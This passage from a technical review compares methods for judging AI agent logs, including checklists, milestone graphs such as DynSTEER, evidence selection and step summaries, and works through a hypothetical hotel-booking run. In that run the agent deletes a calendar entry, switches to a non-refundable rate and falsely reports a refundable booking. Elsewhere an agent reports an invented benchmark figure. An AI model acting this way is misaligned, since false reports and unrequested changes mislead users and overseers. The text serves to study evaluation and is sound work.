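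In another case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The model's list gave credit for correct arithmetic using an invented rate of 3%, while the human list required the response to ask for the missing rate.

These results don't apply directly to agents, because *RubricBench* tests written responses, not logs. Its pairs were also chosen to be difficult, and in many of them the worse response was longer or better formatted, which is why several judges without a list did worse than a coin toss. Human lists would probably help less on ordinary pairs.

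Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), in *Agentic CLEAR*, found a similar problem with agents. Their software uses a model to write a checklist from the task description and then check the run against it. They compared some of these checklists with the benchmarks' own criteria. In τ²-Bench, the customer-service test that Guo and colleagues also used, the agent should refuse many requests. The model had only the request to work from, so it wrote checklists that reward the agent for doing what the customer asked.

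For example, a customer might demand a refund that the airline's rules forbid. A list written from the request alone would include "The agent issues the refund", and an agent that correctly refused would fail. To avoid this, whoever writes the list needs the company's policy as well as the request. Yehudai and colleagues looked at a sample of tasks and don't say how many lists had this fault.

The lists for AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, had a milder problem. For a shopping task, the model correctly listed the steps of finding the shopping list, filling the cart and checking out. The benchmark's own criteria instead test the result, including that exactly one new order exists and that no address has changed. A judge using the model's list might miss a second order.

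Such lists can be worse than no list. Yehudai and colleagues tested seven sets of runs with two judge models each and measured how well the scores separated successful runs from failed ones. In 13 of the 14 comparisons, an overall score for the log did better than the share of checklist items met. On a small set of SWE-bench tasks, the checklist scores were barely above chance, with AUCs of 0.505 and 0.524. Oddly, the one exception was GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, where the lists should have done worst. That set has only 50 runs, though, so the result may be noise.

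In *RubricBench*, by contrast, all seven models did better with their own list than with none. This is probably because a chatbot request usually contains most of what matters, while an agent's success may depend on a policy or a hidden test that the request doesn't mention.

### Requirements that people notice only afterwards

Human lists are not complete either. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an agent on research paper abstracts and charts. A model wrote an initial checklist for each task. The person then commented on the agent's draft or edited it, and after each round a model turned that feedback into new checklist items, which the person could correct.

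The researchers scored the agent's first attempts against three kinds of requirements lists. On lists written by a model alone, the abstracts averaged 98.3% and the charts 88.7%, although people later revised both heavily. On lists based on those revisions, the same attempts averaged 82.3% and 66.4%. The revision-based lists caught about as many failures in the abstracts as lists people had written in advance, and 17.9% more in the charts.

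The researchers suspect that the difference between abstracts and charts is due to who wrote the lists in advance. Experienced doctoral students wrote those for abstracts, while less specialized workers wrote those for charts. The comparison also put the human lists at a disadvantage, because each person wrote a single general list for all the tasks of one type.

A low score doesn't prove that a list is good, because unreasonable items also lower the score. Around 30% of the items in the revised lists were personal, meaning that at most 60% of the other participants' lists for the same task covered them. For instance, one writer liked numbered points and another avoided them. Such tastes matter for an assistant that works for one person, but in a benchmark they should be optional, like the preferences in DevAI.

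People discover requirements by looking at results. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed people grading the outputs of language models and found that they revised their criteria as they graded, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are. Some of the criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so they could hardly have written them down beforehand.

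Freezing the list before reading a run, as GCPC does, stops a writer from fitting the list to the run, a problem that Rosset and colleagues observed. But a writer who has never seen any run will miss some of the ways agents go wrong.

A writer can reconcile the two positions by drafting the list from the task, revising it after trying it on a few practice runs, and freezing it before scoring new ones. The *PPT-EVAL* team did roughly this. Its reviewers tried each list on attempts with different degrees of completion, and the team fixed further problems before scoring any agents for the benchmark. If a later run exposes a missing requirement, the writer can add it to the list, provided that the judge then rescores every run with the new version.

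A requirement that the writer thinks of while reading a run belongs on the list only if the user's request supports it and it is fair to runs the writer hasn't seen. R5 in the hotel checklist would qualify even if the writer had thought of its wording only after reading the log, because Ana needs the current confirmation whatever the agent does. An item that rewards a lower price would not qualify.

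### Choosing an author

If a verdict will decide whether an agent may spend money or handle customers' accounts, people should write or correct every list, preferably with a second person checking. At the rate of *PPT-EVAL*, 100 tasks would take about 125 hours, which most organizations facing such a decision can spare. If there are more tasks than people can check, dropping some is better than trusting lists that nobody has read.

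GCPC's approach makes more sense for a large benchmark or training set with reliable verifiers, because reviewers can focus on the items that no existing test covers. On SkillsBench, they would have read about 126 items instead of 713. Reviewers should also look for missing requirements, since no automatic check will find those.

Without verifiers, a model can still draft the lists from the request and any policies that apply, but people should correct a random sample before anyone relies on the rest. If most of the sample needs serious changes, as it did in *PPT-EVAL*, people should correct the remaining lists too.

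Requirements written by a model alone are good enough when a wrong verdict does little harm, such as when a developer is choosing which runs to read. Even then, the developer should also get a verdict based on the whole log, and should not use requirements written only from the request for any task the agent may be right to refuse.

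## Milestones and the order in which they must be reached

The hotel checklist is enough for a verdict, but it shows little about an unfinished run. An agent that ran out of steps while comparing rooms would fail R1 to R5, and so would an agent that never looked for a hotel. We can distinguish these runs by their milestones, the intermediate states that every acceptable run must reach. We can also use milestones to divide a log at points that matter to the task instead of at every twentieth step.

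The difficulty lies in the word "every". A milestone that describes one good method will fail agents that found another.

### When an intermediate state deserves its own check

An intermediate check is most useful when the final state can't show that the agent did the work. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) marked the indispensable steps, or *key nodes*, of 542 tasks on live websites. To find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, for example, the agent must reach the page of upcoming films, filter it by genre and sort it by popularity. The researchers found that reaching the last key node was enough to prove success in only 46 of the 104 tasks in their test set.

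This finding shows only that a single check at the end often isn't enough. A checklist like the one for the hotel makes several checks at the end. If the final page shows both the genre and the sort order, two final-state requirements check the same things as two key nodes.

To identify key nodes, the annotators asked whether an agent could complete the task without a particular click or entry. They ignored the action if it could. Otherwise, they looked for the action's result in the page's URL, and if it appeared there, they checked the URL instead of the click. An agent can then reach the resulting page by any route, and the check still works after the site changes its layout.

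Likewise, a checklist should prescribe the order of two milestones only if no acceptable run could reach them in the reverse order. It should prescribe an order for the hotel booking and its email, but not for filtering and sorting on Rotten Tomatoes, where the agent can do either first.

Some tasks have no clear milestones. Pan and colleagues started with 780 tasks and dropped 142 because they were ambiguous or their key nodes were hard to define. They also concede that annotators may overlook a valid route, in which case a correct run loses points.

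An agent can also reach more milestones without completing more tasks. In one experiment, an agent based on GPT-4 received feedback during its runs based on the key nodes that humans had marked. The share of key nodes it reached rose from 46.9% to 52.3%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 16.9% to 12.3%. That fall amounts to about six of the 130 tasks and may be due to chance.

### From a fixed sequence to a graph

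Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, took a stricter approach and gave each task a single sequence of subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave of a simulated kitchen, the agent must open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. For tasks of this kind, the score after step *t*, called the *progress rate*, is

rₜ = max over i ≤ t of [(1/K) × Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)]

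Here K is the number of subgoals, sᵢ is the state after step i, and f is 1 if that state matches subgoal gₖ and 0 if it doesn't. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25.

Because the formula keeps the highest value so far, an agent doesn't lose progress when it undoes its own work. In effect, each subgoal only has to be true at some point during the run. This is suitable for measuring how far the agent got, but not for judging whether it succeeded. AgentBoard reports the success rate separately.

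The team removed alternative routes by editing about 5% of the problems so that each goal had only one possible sequence of subgoals, although an agent could still take detours along the way. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but nobody can edit a real user's request in the same way.

To test the progress rate, four of the authors rated 60 runs of each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their average rating had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate on every task (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). But the raters presumably knew how their own team had divided the tasks, which would make agreement more likely.

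A later extension, *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), writes each subgoal as a short note and uses a language model to judge whether the agent achieved it. Developers therefore don't have to build matching software for every dataset, but the milestone results are only as reliable as the model's judgments.

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, left agents more freedom by arranging milestones in a directed acyclic graph, the structure that DevAI uses for its prerequisites. In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message from a phone whose mobile service is off. There are four milestones:

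1. The phone's mobile service is on.
2. The agent has looked up the contact, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called the messaging tool, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

A program compares each milestone with the state after every turn and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. For milestone 4, it takes the geometric mean of the similarities for the number and the text. If the number is correct and the text has a similarity of 0.64, the milestone gets √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8. If the number is wrong, the milestone gets 0, whatever the text. The program then finds the pairing of milestones with turns that has the highest average similarity while following the graph's order. If the other three milestones match perfectly, the run scores 0.95.

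ToolSandbox calls its prohibitions *minefields*, and a run that triggers one scores 0 whatever else it achieved. In one scenario, the agent has no tool for finding the current time. It must not call the tool that calculates the difference between two times, because it would have to make one of them up, as GPT-4 did when it called the tool.

An agent can also avoid a minefield by doing very little. On scenarios that withhold a necessary tool, the small model Mistral-7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, even though GPT-4o had the higher overall average, 73.0 to Mistral's 29.8. Lu and colleagues explain that Mistral often failed to recognize when it should call a tool. An agent could likewise satisfy R6 in the hotel checklist by doing very little.

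ToolSandbox also lets a milestone require that a particular database has stayed unchanged since an earlier milestone. In the hotel run, checking that the calendar stayed unchanged between the booking and the final message would catch the deletion at step 84, but only if the writer of the milestones had thought to check the calendar.

The scores that these three benchmarks reported in 2024 are now out of date. GPT-4 had the best results on AgentBoard (a progress rate of 70.0% and a success rate of 47.9%) and on WebCanvas (48.8% of key nodes and 23.1% of tasks), while GPT-4o had the highest average on ToolSandbox (73.0). The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported that by October 2025 GPT-5 had completed 42.3% of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, which also uses live websites but has a different set of tasks from WebCanvas.

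The main obstacle to using milestones more widely is the work of writing them. For ToolSandbox, one expert wrote each scenario and another acted as the agent to test it. The team then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models. Lu and colleagues say the writers needed deep knowledge of the tools and many attempts, and suggest automating the work. As Qin and colleagues point out, people generally create such milestones together with the benchmark, so a team with new tasks has to write its own.

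### How DynSTEER builds its graph

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, have a language model write the graph before the run starts. The model receives the user's request, a catalogue of the available tools and some information about the initial state. It doesn't see a reference solution or the final tests. The process has four steps:

1. **Write several plans.** The model, Qwen3-Max, aims to produce six candidate graphs. Each one lists milestones, the order between them, forbidden actions, and values that one milestone passes to another, such as a confirmation number. The prompt tells the model to include a milestone only if every valid run needs it, and to look for real alternatives, such as a different tool.
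2. **Discard invalid plans.** Ordinary code rejects any graph that names a tool that doesn't exist, contains a loop, or uses a value before any milestone could have produced it.
3. **Take a vote.** A milestone stays only if more than half of the valid graphs contain it, which means at least four out of six. Two milestones count as the same if they use the same tool in the same role. The links that set the order go through a similar vote.
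4. **Remove redundant links.** If the search must precede the room details and the details must precede the booking, a separate link from search to booking adds nothing.

The vote removes steps that only one or two plans happened to use. But agreement among plans doesn't prove that a step is necessary, especially when one model wrote all of them. If five of the six plans begin with a hotel search, the search becomes a milestone, even though an agent could go straight to the page of a hotel it already knows.

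Voting on each link separately could produce a loop. Suppose three plans order the same milestones as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The links from A to B, from B to C and from C to A each appear in two of the three plans, so all three pass the vote. This seems to be only a theoretical problem, because none of the graphs DynSTEER compiled for ToolSandbox had a loop.

ToolSandbox has expert-written graphs, so Shi and colleagues could compare the two:

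| | Share of DynSTEER's items that the experts also had (precision) | Share of the experts' items that DynSTEER found (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool operations | 84.0% | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| Forbidden actions | 91.8% | 75.3% | 82.7% |

The tool-operation figures are micro-averages, which count every operation equally. They are good for graphs that no person has corrected, but about one in six operations has no counterpart in an expert's graph, and a quarter of the forbidden actions are missing. The missing prohibitions are more serious if the agent can spend money or delete data. An extra operation may reflect a harmless difference of opinion, or it may rule out a valid route.

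### Following the hotel run through a graph

For the hotel task, DynSTEER might produce a graph with five milestones. The search comes before the room details, both the details and the card choice come before the booking, and the booking comes before the email to Ana. The agent can choose the card at any time before it books.

During the run, DynSTEER tracks the *ready frontier*, the milestones that the agent hasn't reached yet but whose predecessors it has reached. Only milestones in the frontier can match. At the start, the frontier contains the search and the card choice. After the search at step 14, the room details replace it. The booking becomes ready once the agent has chosen the card at step 52, and the email becomes ready after the booking at step 58. An agent therefore gets no credit for emailing Ana before there is a booking to confirm.

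Under this rule, an unnecessary milestone can prevent an agent from getting credit for later ones. In ToolSandbox, a missed milestone lowers the average. In DynSTEER, an agent that opened a hotel's page directly would never reach the search milestone, so the milestones for the room details, booking and email would never become ready. The agent could do everything the user asked and get credit only for choosing a card. It would be safer to treat a valid booking without a search as evidence that the search wasn't necessary, or that the software had failed to recognize it.

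When the agent reaches a milestone, DynSTEER judges the stretch of the log that ends there and begins at the milestone's *immediate dominator*. This is the nearest earlier milestone that lies on every path, or single chain of links, from the start of the graph. Two paths lead to the booking, one through the search and the room details and the other through the card choice. They share no milestone before the booking, so its dominator is the start, even though the run has to complete both paths. Every path to the email passes through the booking, so the stretch judged for the email begins no earlier than the booking.

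| Milestone | Reached at step | Immediate dominator | Steps to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14 | Start | 0–14 |
| Room details | 31 | Search | 14–31 |
| Card choice | 52 | Start | 0–52 |
| Booking | 58 | Start | 0–58 |
| Email to Ana | 71 | Booking | 58–71 |

The booking's stretch is sensible because it includes both the room's terms at step 31 and the card at step 52. A fixed window from step 41 to step 60 would leave out the terms. The email's stretch is also short, at about 20,000 tokens.

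But dominators don't guarantee short stretches. The stretch for the booking has about 87,000 tokens, nearly half the log. Each stretch includes whatever else the agent was doing at the time, so Shi and colleagues' claim that the method cleanly separates independent branches is doubtful. For example, the stretch for the card choice contains the search and the room details, which are unrelated to that choice. Counting repeats, the five stretches total 156 steps, more than the whole log, though none goes past step 71.

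### After the last milestone

The agent deletes the calendar entry at step 84 and changes the rate at step 97. Both steps fall outside these five stretches, so a judge given only the stretches will find nothing wrong. DynSTEER also never withdraws credit for a milestone it has accepted.

The algorithm in the paper's appendix has no closing stage. When the run ends, the software completes its report. It still compares every event, including those at the end of the run, with the list of forbidden actions. It would stop the run at step 84 if the graph prohibited deleting calendar entries, or at step 97 if the graph prohibited switching to a non-refundable rate.

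A milestone can also be a message to the user. If the graph ended with the agent's final report, and the email were its only predecessor, the last stretch would run from step 71 to step 120 and include the deletion and the rate change. Whether DynSTEER would miss what the hotel graph misses therefore depends on the graph it compiles.

Even then, the judge may not look for the right problem, because its prompt defines success as meeting the current stage's goal and treats the user's request as background. A judge deciding whether the agent reported its booking could notice the new rate, but it has no instruction to check that the room is still refundable or that Ana has the current confirmation. The checklist still needs R2 and R5 for those checks.

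### Scoring a stage and stopping a run

DynSTEER scores each stretch on some or all of seven dimensions: progress, state consistency, tool quality, efficiency, safety, interaction quality and recovery. The first level is ordinary code that checks things like error codes and the format of tool calls. If a dimension scores below 0.60 or its score is very uncertain, it goes to a more thorough judge at the next level. The second level is a language model that scores several dimensions at once, and the third is a language model that examines a single dimension in depth. A dimension that scores below 0.40 goes straight to the third level. This keeps costs down, with roughly one judge call for every 5 to 15 steps the agent takes.

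The weights of the dimensions also change from stage to stage. With the paper's settings, DynSTEER multiplies each weight by exp(1 − s + u), where s is the dimension's score and u its uncertainty, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If tool quality scores 0.9 and efficiency 0.3, with equal weights and no uncertainty, the stage score is 0.60. The weights then become 0.35 and 0.65 for the next stage, where the same two scores produce only 0.51. A lasting weakness therefore counts for more at each stage, which helps to expose it, but identical work can receive different scores depending on what the agent did earlier.

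DynSTEER can end a run early for any of these reasons:

- The agent attempts a forbidden action.
- A stage scores below 0.40.
- The agent makes no progress towards any ready milestone for 16 observations in a row.

The last rule would be risky in the hotel run. After its search at step 14, the agent takes 16 steps before it reads the room's details at step 31. If each of these steps counts as one observation and none counts as partial progress, DynSTEER would stop the run at step 30, long before the agent made a mistake.

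On average, the stops would have saved 17.74% of the steps on ToolSandbox and 8.40% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in large software projects. Shi and colleagues calculated these savings by replaying finished runs, so they didn't interrupt any agent. They don't report how often DynSTEER would have stopped a run that succeeded.

An example from the DynSTEER paper suggests that the method can reject a run that succeeds. An agent had to set a reminder and made four faulty tool calls before getting it right. ToolSandbox's evaluator gave the complete run a perfect score, but DynSTEER gave one stage 0.272, low enough to trigger a stop. The researchers present this as a strength of DynSTEER because ToolSandbox's evaluator did not penalize the faulty calls. For a user who only wants the reminder, rejecting the run would be a false fail.

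### How well DynSTEER separates models

The main result concerns *discriminability*, or how far apart an evaluation method places different models. Shi and colleagues compute it as

DS = (σ / μ) × √(share of model pairs more than 1 point apart)

where μ is the average of the models' scores and σ is their standard deviation. They tested four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families:

| | Whole-run score | DynSTEER |
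|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 0.0270 | 0.0500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0324 | 0.0857 |

These are increases of 85% and 164%, but they don't show that DynSTEER's verdicts are more accurate, because a judge biased against one model could also spread the scores out. DynSTEER reversed the order of one of the six model pairs on ToolSandbox and two of the six on SWE-bench Pro, and the study has no human verdicts to show which order is right.

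The formula can count two models as separated on a small difference, as it did with the pair that changed places on ToolSandbox. Qwen3-Max was 0.06 points ahead of Qwen-Plus under the benchmark's own evaluator and 1.12 points behind under DynSTEER, just enough to count as separated. But each model's score varied between repeats with a standard deviation of about 0.95, so the 1.12-point difference may well be noise.

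The comparisons have other limits. On ToolSandbox, the whole-run score comes from the benchmark's own milestone software, so the test doesn't show whether a language model judges better in stages than when it reads the whole log at once. On SWE-bench Pro, the whole-run score comes from a language model, which also sees the test results. But only 39 of the 100 sampled tasks remained after the researchers removed those whose software environment failed to load. They also didn't compare DynSTEER with fixed windows on either benchmark, so the results don't show whether its stretches work better than cutting the log every 20 steps.

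They did test the method's components on 100 ToolSandbox scenarios:

| Version | Discriminability |
|---|---|
| ToolSandbox's own evaluator | 0.0228 |
| Complete DynSTEER | 0.0528 |
| Without changing weights | 0.0414 |
| Without language-model judges | 0.0439 |
| Without either | 0.0311 |
| Without early stopping | 0.0286 |

Without early stopping, DynSTEER keeps only about a fifth of its advantage over ToolSandbox's evaluator. Most of the advantage therefore depends on stopping runs early, and nobody has counted how many of those stops are mistakes. In the main experiment, DynSTEER stopped 27% of Qwen3-Max's runs and 17% to 19% of the other models' runs. If many of those stops were wrong, some of the extra spread between the models is error.

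## Finding the part of the log that bears on each requirement

In the hotel run, the main evidence on whether the final booking is refundable (R2) is at step 98, where the tool output marks the new rate as non-refundable. The log has 120 steps, and several earlier ones suggest that the booking is refundable. To get such evidence to the judge, evaluators can send the whole log once for each requirement, select relevant steps beforehand, let the judge search the log, summarize every step, or carry the checklist from one window of the log to the next. They can also cut the log at milestones, as DynSTEER does. Each method has its own typical error, and some of these errors matter more for some requirements than for others.

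### How much evidence a verdict needs

A judge can confirm that something happened from a single step. If the user asks the agent to play a video, one screenshot of the video playing is enough, and the judge can ignore the rest of the log. But to confirm that something never happened, the judge needs the whole log. R6 passes only if no step charged the company card, so the judge has to check all 120 steps.

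| Scope | Evidence that the requirement is met | Evidence that it is unmet |
|---|---|---|
| True at some point | One step | The whole log |
| Never true | The whole log | One step |
| True at the end | The last relevant change and everything after it | The same |

For R2, this means steps 97 and 98, plus steps 99 to 120 to confirm that the agent didn't change the booking again.

A language model doesn't always have to read the whole log. If every payment goes through one tool, a short program can list the calls to that tool, and the judge can decide R6 from the list. The shortcut fails when the agent pays by clicking through a website, because a payment may then look like any other click.

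The same problem arises when the agent claims that something is absent. Rosset and colleagues accept a report that no online booking is available if none of the pages in the screenshots offers it and there is no general reason to expect it. But they reject an answer about the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference if the agent looked at only one of the conference's two divisions. A judge that saw only the screenshot with the team the agent named might accept that answer.

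Words like "cheapest" also imply that something is absent, namely a cheaper item that meets the same conditions. An annotator who worked with Rosset and colleagues describes a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters, and the annotator was inclined to accept its choice until the automated judge pointed out a cheaper car in the same results. The decisive evidence was about a car the agent hadn't chosen, so a search for screenshots of the chosen car could have missed it.

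### The whole log, once per requirement

The judges in *Odysseys* and *MyPCBench* read the whole log again for each requirement. Scoring one agent takes 1,225 calls to the judge on *Odysseys* and 1,191 on *MyPCBench*. In *MyPCBench*, the judge also gets the task instruction.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81 steps per *Odysseys* task, with one screenshot per step, for a total of about 16,000 screenshots. The judge goes through a task's screenshots again for each of its roughly six requirements, so it has to process about 100,000. Both benchmarks keep this affordable by using a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as the judge.

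The judge receives the whole log and assesses each requirement separately, so a mistake about one can't influence the verdict on another. Asking about one requirement at a time also seems to help, since the verdicts on single *Odysseys* requirements agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.79).

But the judge still has a long log in front of it and can still stop reading too soon.

Separate calls can also rely on different parts of the log. Suppose the R3 call takes the price from step 97, and the R2 call takes the cancellation terms from step 58. Together, the two verdicts describe a refundable room at €120 a night, which the agent never booked. To prevent this, the evaluator can first find the final booking's confirmation number and include it in all six calls.

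### Selecting the evidence first

WebJudge, the judge built for Online-Mind2Web, leaves out most of the screenshots. As Rosset and colleagues describe it, a model first extracts the key points of the task, then scores each screenshot for relevance from 1 to 5. The software keeps the screenshots that reach a threshold. The judge then receives these with the complete list of actions and decides whether the run succeeded. It doesn't see the agent's final answer, which may contain false claims. Rosset and colleagues give two limits for the number of screenshots WebJudge keeps, five in one place and about 30 to 50 in another.

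With a limit of five, one part of a task could easily crowd out another. In the hotel run, pages of search results and room details might fill all five places, leaving none for Ana's email.

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built, selects screenshots for each requirement separately:

1. A model receives one screenshot and the full checklist, and scores the screenshot's relevance to each requirement. The scores in the paper's example range from 0 to 10. These calls run in parallel, and a small model can handle them.
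2. If a requirement has a screenshot with a score above 7, the software ignores earlier screenshots that scored below 5.
3. The software keeps the highest-scoring screenshots for each requirement, up to a set limit. In a tie, it prefers the later one.
4. A model examines each selected screenshot and extracts the evidence that bears on the requirement.
5. A model scores the checklist using this evidence. It has already scored it once from the text of the agent's actions alone. Where the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, the screenshots take precedence.

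The two rounds of scoring help expose false claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%.

This process takes many calls. With a limit of five screenshots per requirement, a run with 47 screenshots and three requirements needed 65 calls, 47 of which scored the screenshots for relevance.

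Rosset and colleagues observe that most runs are fairly linear, so later screenshots tend to bear on later requirements. In a task to find a recommended face wash and then buy it on Amazon, nearly all the relevant screenshots for the recommendation came before those for the purchase. Cutting such a run into windows by position would separate the screenshots for the two requirements quite well. The hotel run is harder to divide this way because the agent returns to the booking 39 steps after making it.

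Preferring later screenshots suits R1 to R5, which concern the end of the run, but it is risky for prohibitions. If the agent had charged the company card at step 20, on a page that showed only the card's last four digits, that page might score 4 for R6. If a later payment page named the user's personal card and scored 8, the software would ignore step 20, and R6 would pass.

Rosset and colleagues say the relevance score shows which screenshots are most relevant to a requirement, or most indicative of success. These criteria differ for R2, because step 98 is highly relevant but indicates failure. A model looking for signs of success could therefore give it a low score. The instructions should ask for evidence of both success and failure.

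Suppose the model selects steps 14, 31, 58 and 71 for R2. These steps show the agent finding a refundable room and booking it, so the judge accepts the requirement and cites real steps as proof. The verdict is wrong even though the reasoning is sound, and a stronger judge wouldn't help because nothing in the input reveals the mistake. The Universal Verifier's optional majority vote wouldn't help either, because voting starts after the selection and every vote uses the same screenshots.

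The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot but passes only a few to the later stages, so Rosset and colleagues are too optimistic when they say they designed it to let no relevant screenshot go undetected. They don't report how often the selection omits a screenshot that the judge needed. The Universal Verifier agreed with human outcome labels better than WebJudge did, but it also had a detailed checklist and two rounds of scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

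Even a low error rate can affect many runs. If the selection is complete for 95% of requirements and its errors are independent, it is complete for all six of a task's requirements in only about 74% of runs (0.95⁶). An evaluator can estimate the error rate by asking people to mark the decisive steps in a sample of logs and counting how many of those steps the model misses.

### Letting the judge look things up

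Instead of choosing the evidence in advance, an evaluator can give the judge tools to find it. Zhuge and colleagues tried this in 2024 on the software projects that three coding agents produced for DevAI. They started with eight components and kept the five that worked best together:

- *Graph* maps the project's files and the links between them.
- *Locate* finds the file or folder that a requirement refers to.
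- *Read* opens files, including images, videos and documents.
- *Retrieve* finds relevant passages in long texts, such as the agent's log.
- *Ask* decides whether the requirement is met.

The researchers added these one at a time and compared the verdicts on one agent, OpenHands, with the consensus that three human evaluators had reached after discussion:

| Components | Same verdict as the human consensus |
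|---|---|
| Ask | 65.0% |
| Ask, graph | 76.0% |
| Ask, graph, read | 82.2% |
| Ask, graph, read, locate | 90.4% |
| All five | 90.2% |

Finding the right file raised agreement by about eight points, even though the judge could already open files. Each gain depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the components.

The results for all three agents, with the log available, were also good for the time:

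| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without these tools | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the five components | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average human evaluator | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority of the three humans | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The judge with tools agreed with the consensus more often than the average evaluator did, even though the evaluators had helped form that consensus. It cost about as much as the judge without tools ($30.58 versus $29.63) but took 118 minutes instead of 11.

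When neither judge had the log, the judge without tools accepted only 11.5% of OpenHands' requirements, while the human consensus accepted 42.9%. It agreed with the consensus 60.4% of the time, barely more than the 57.1% it would have achieved by rejecting everything. The errors of a judge that can't find the evidence may therefore be mostly false fails, at least when the missing evidence would show success.

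These results are less informative about long logs, because much of the evidence was in small projects with a few hundred lines of code. Adding the log raised the tool-using judge's agreement by 3.6 points for MetaGPT and 2.7 for GPT-Pilot, and didn't improve it for OpenHands.

Zhuge and colleagues rejected three components of their judge. They hoped a memory of earlier verdicts would help with later requirements, but a wrong verdict could lead to more wrong ones. The planning component made the judge's behavior unstable, and the projects were too small to benefit from an extra code search tool.

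A search that returns nothing can mislead the judge. If the judge searches for the company card's number and finds no match, the agent may never have charged the card, or the card may appear in the log under a nickname. The judge must also know when to keep looking. Whether it does probably depends on the model, since search tools helped GPT-5.5 but not Qwen 3.6 27B in *AgentHorizon*.

### Summarizing every step

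*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* presents CRATE, a method for judging agents that operate phones. CRATE shortens the log without dropping any steps. For each step, a model receives the task, the action and the screenshot taken before the action. It describes the action's direct effect and anything on the screen that relates to the task. Another model call receives the task, all the descriptions and the final screenshot. It lists the task's conditions and looks for clear evidence that each one was met. The run fails if any condition is unmet or unclear.

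The CRATE team tested the method on 62 runs on a real phone, 24 successful and 38 failed. They compared it with a judge that received the original screenshots and actions, and with one that saw only the final screenshot. The published rates imply these numbers of mistakes:

| Judge | Input | False passes (of 38) | False fails (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Step summaries | 8 | 2 |
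| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Original screenshots and actions | 26 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Final screenshot only | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Step summaries | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Original screenshots and actions | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Final screenshot only | 1 | 13 |

Summaries greatly improved Qwen's verdicts but prevented only one of GPT-4o's mistakes. Both models are old, and newer ones that handle long inputs better may benefit as little as GPT-4o did. The final screenshot often lacked proof of success, so judges using it gave the fewest false passes but also rejected many good runs.

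CRATE's descriptions of effects are predictions, because the model doesn't see what happened after the action. At step 58 of the hotel run, it might write that the agent books the room even if the site then rejects the card. The error would normally appear in the next screenshot, so only the description of step 59 could record it.

Summaries can also drop details that become important later. A sensible summary of step 71 would be "The agent emails the booking confirmation to Ana," but without the confirmation number, the judge can't tell that the email is outdated after step 98. The model that writes CRATE's summaries sees the task but not a checklist, because the list of conditions comes only in the final call. An evaluator with a checklist could show it to that model and tell it to copy prices, dates, cancellation terms and confirmation numbers exactly.

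Prohibitions seem to suit this method because the model looks at every step. CRATE-S, a version for safety, checks each step for dangers such as destructive actions and privacy violations, then decides from the summaries whether the run was safe. Going by the published rates on a set of 102 safe and 102 unsafe runs, GPT-4o flagged 92 of the unsafe runs and 68 of the safe ones, while Qwen flagged 68 unsafe runs and 25 safe ones. Reading every step gives a judge more chances both to notice a breach and to raise a false alarm. A precise prohibition like R6 should cause fewer false alarms than a broad category like "destructive actions".

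### Carrying the checklist through windows

*VitaBench* divides the log into overlapping windows and records the requirements met so far in a *state vector*, a row of zeros and ones with one entry per requirement. All entries start at 0. After each window, the rule in the paper's main text is equivalent to

new sⱼ = max(old sⱼ, vⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the entry for requirement j, and vⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that requirement satisfied in the current window and 0 otherwise. Once sⱼ reaches 1, it stays 1. The run succeeds only if every entry is 1 at the end.

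If each step of the hotel run counts as one turn, windows of ten turns with an overlap of two produce 15 windows. Suppose the booking record at step 58 states that the room is refundable. R2 then develops like this:

| Steps in the window | What the judge sees | R2 in this window | R2 in the state vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41–50 | No booking | 0 | 0 |
| 49–58 | The agent books a refundable room | 1 | 1 |
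| 89–98 | The new rate is non-refundable | 0 | 1 |
| 113–120 | The agent claims a refundable booking | 0 | 1 |

The judge reads step 98 correctly, but R2 still passes. R5 also passes. It is marked as met when the agent emails Ana at step 71, and the mark stays after her confirmation goes out of date.

The prompt in the appendix lets the judge withdraw marks, so it would allow the right verdict on R2. R5 is harder, because a mark of 1 shows only that the agent sent a suitable email. The judge also needs the confirmation number from that email to compare it with the new one.

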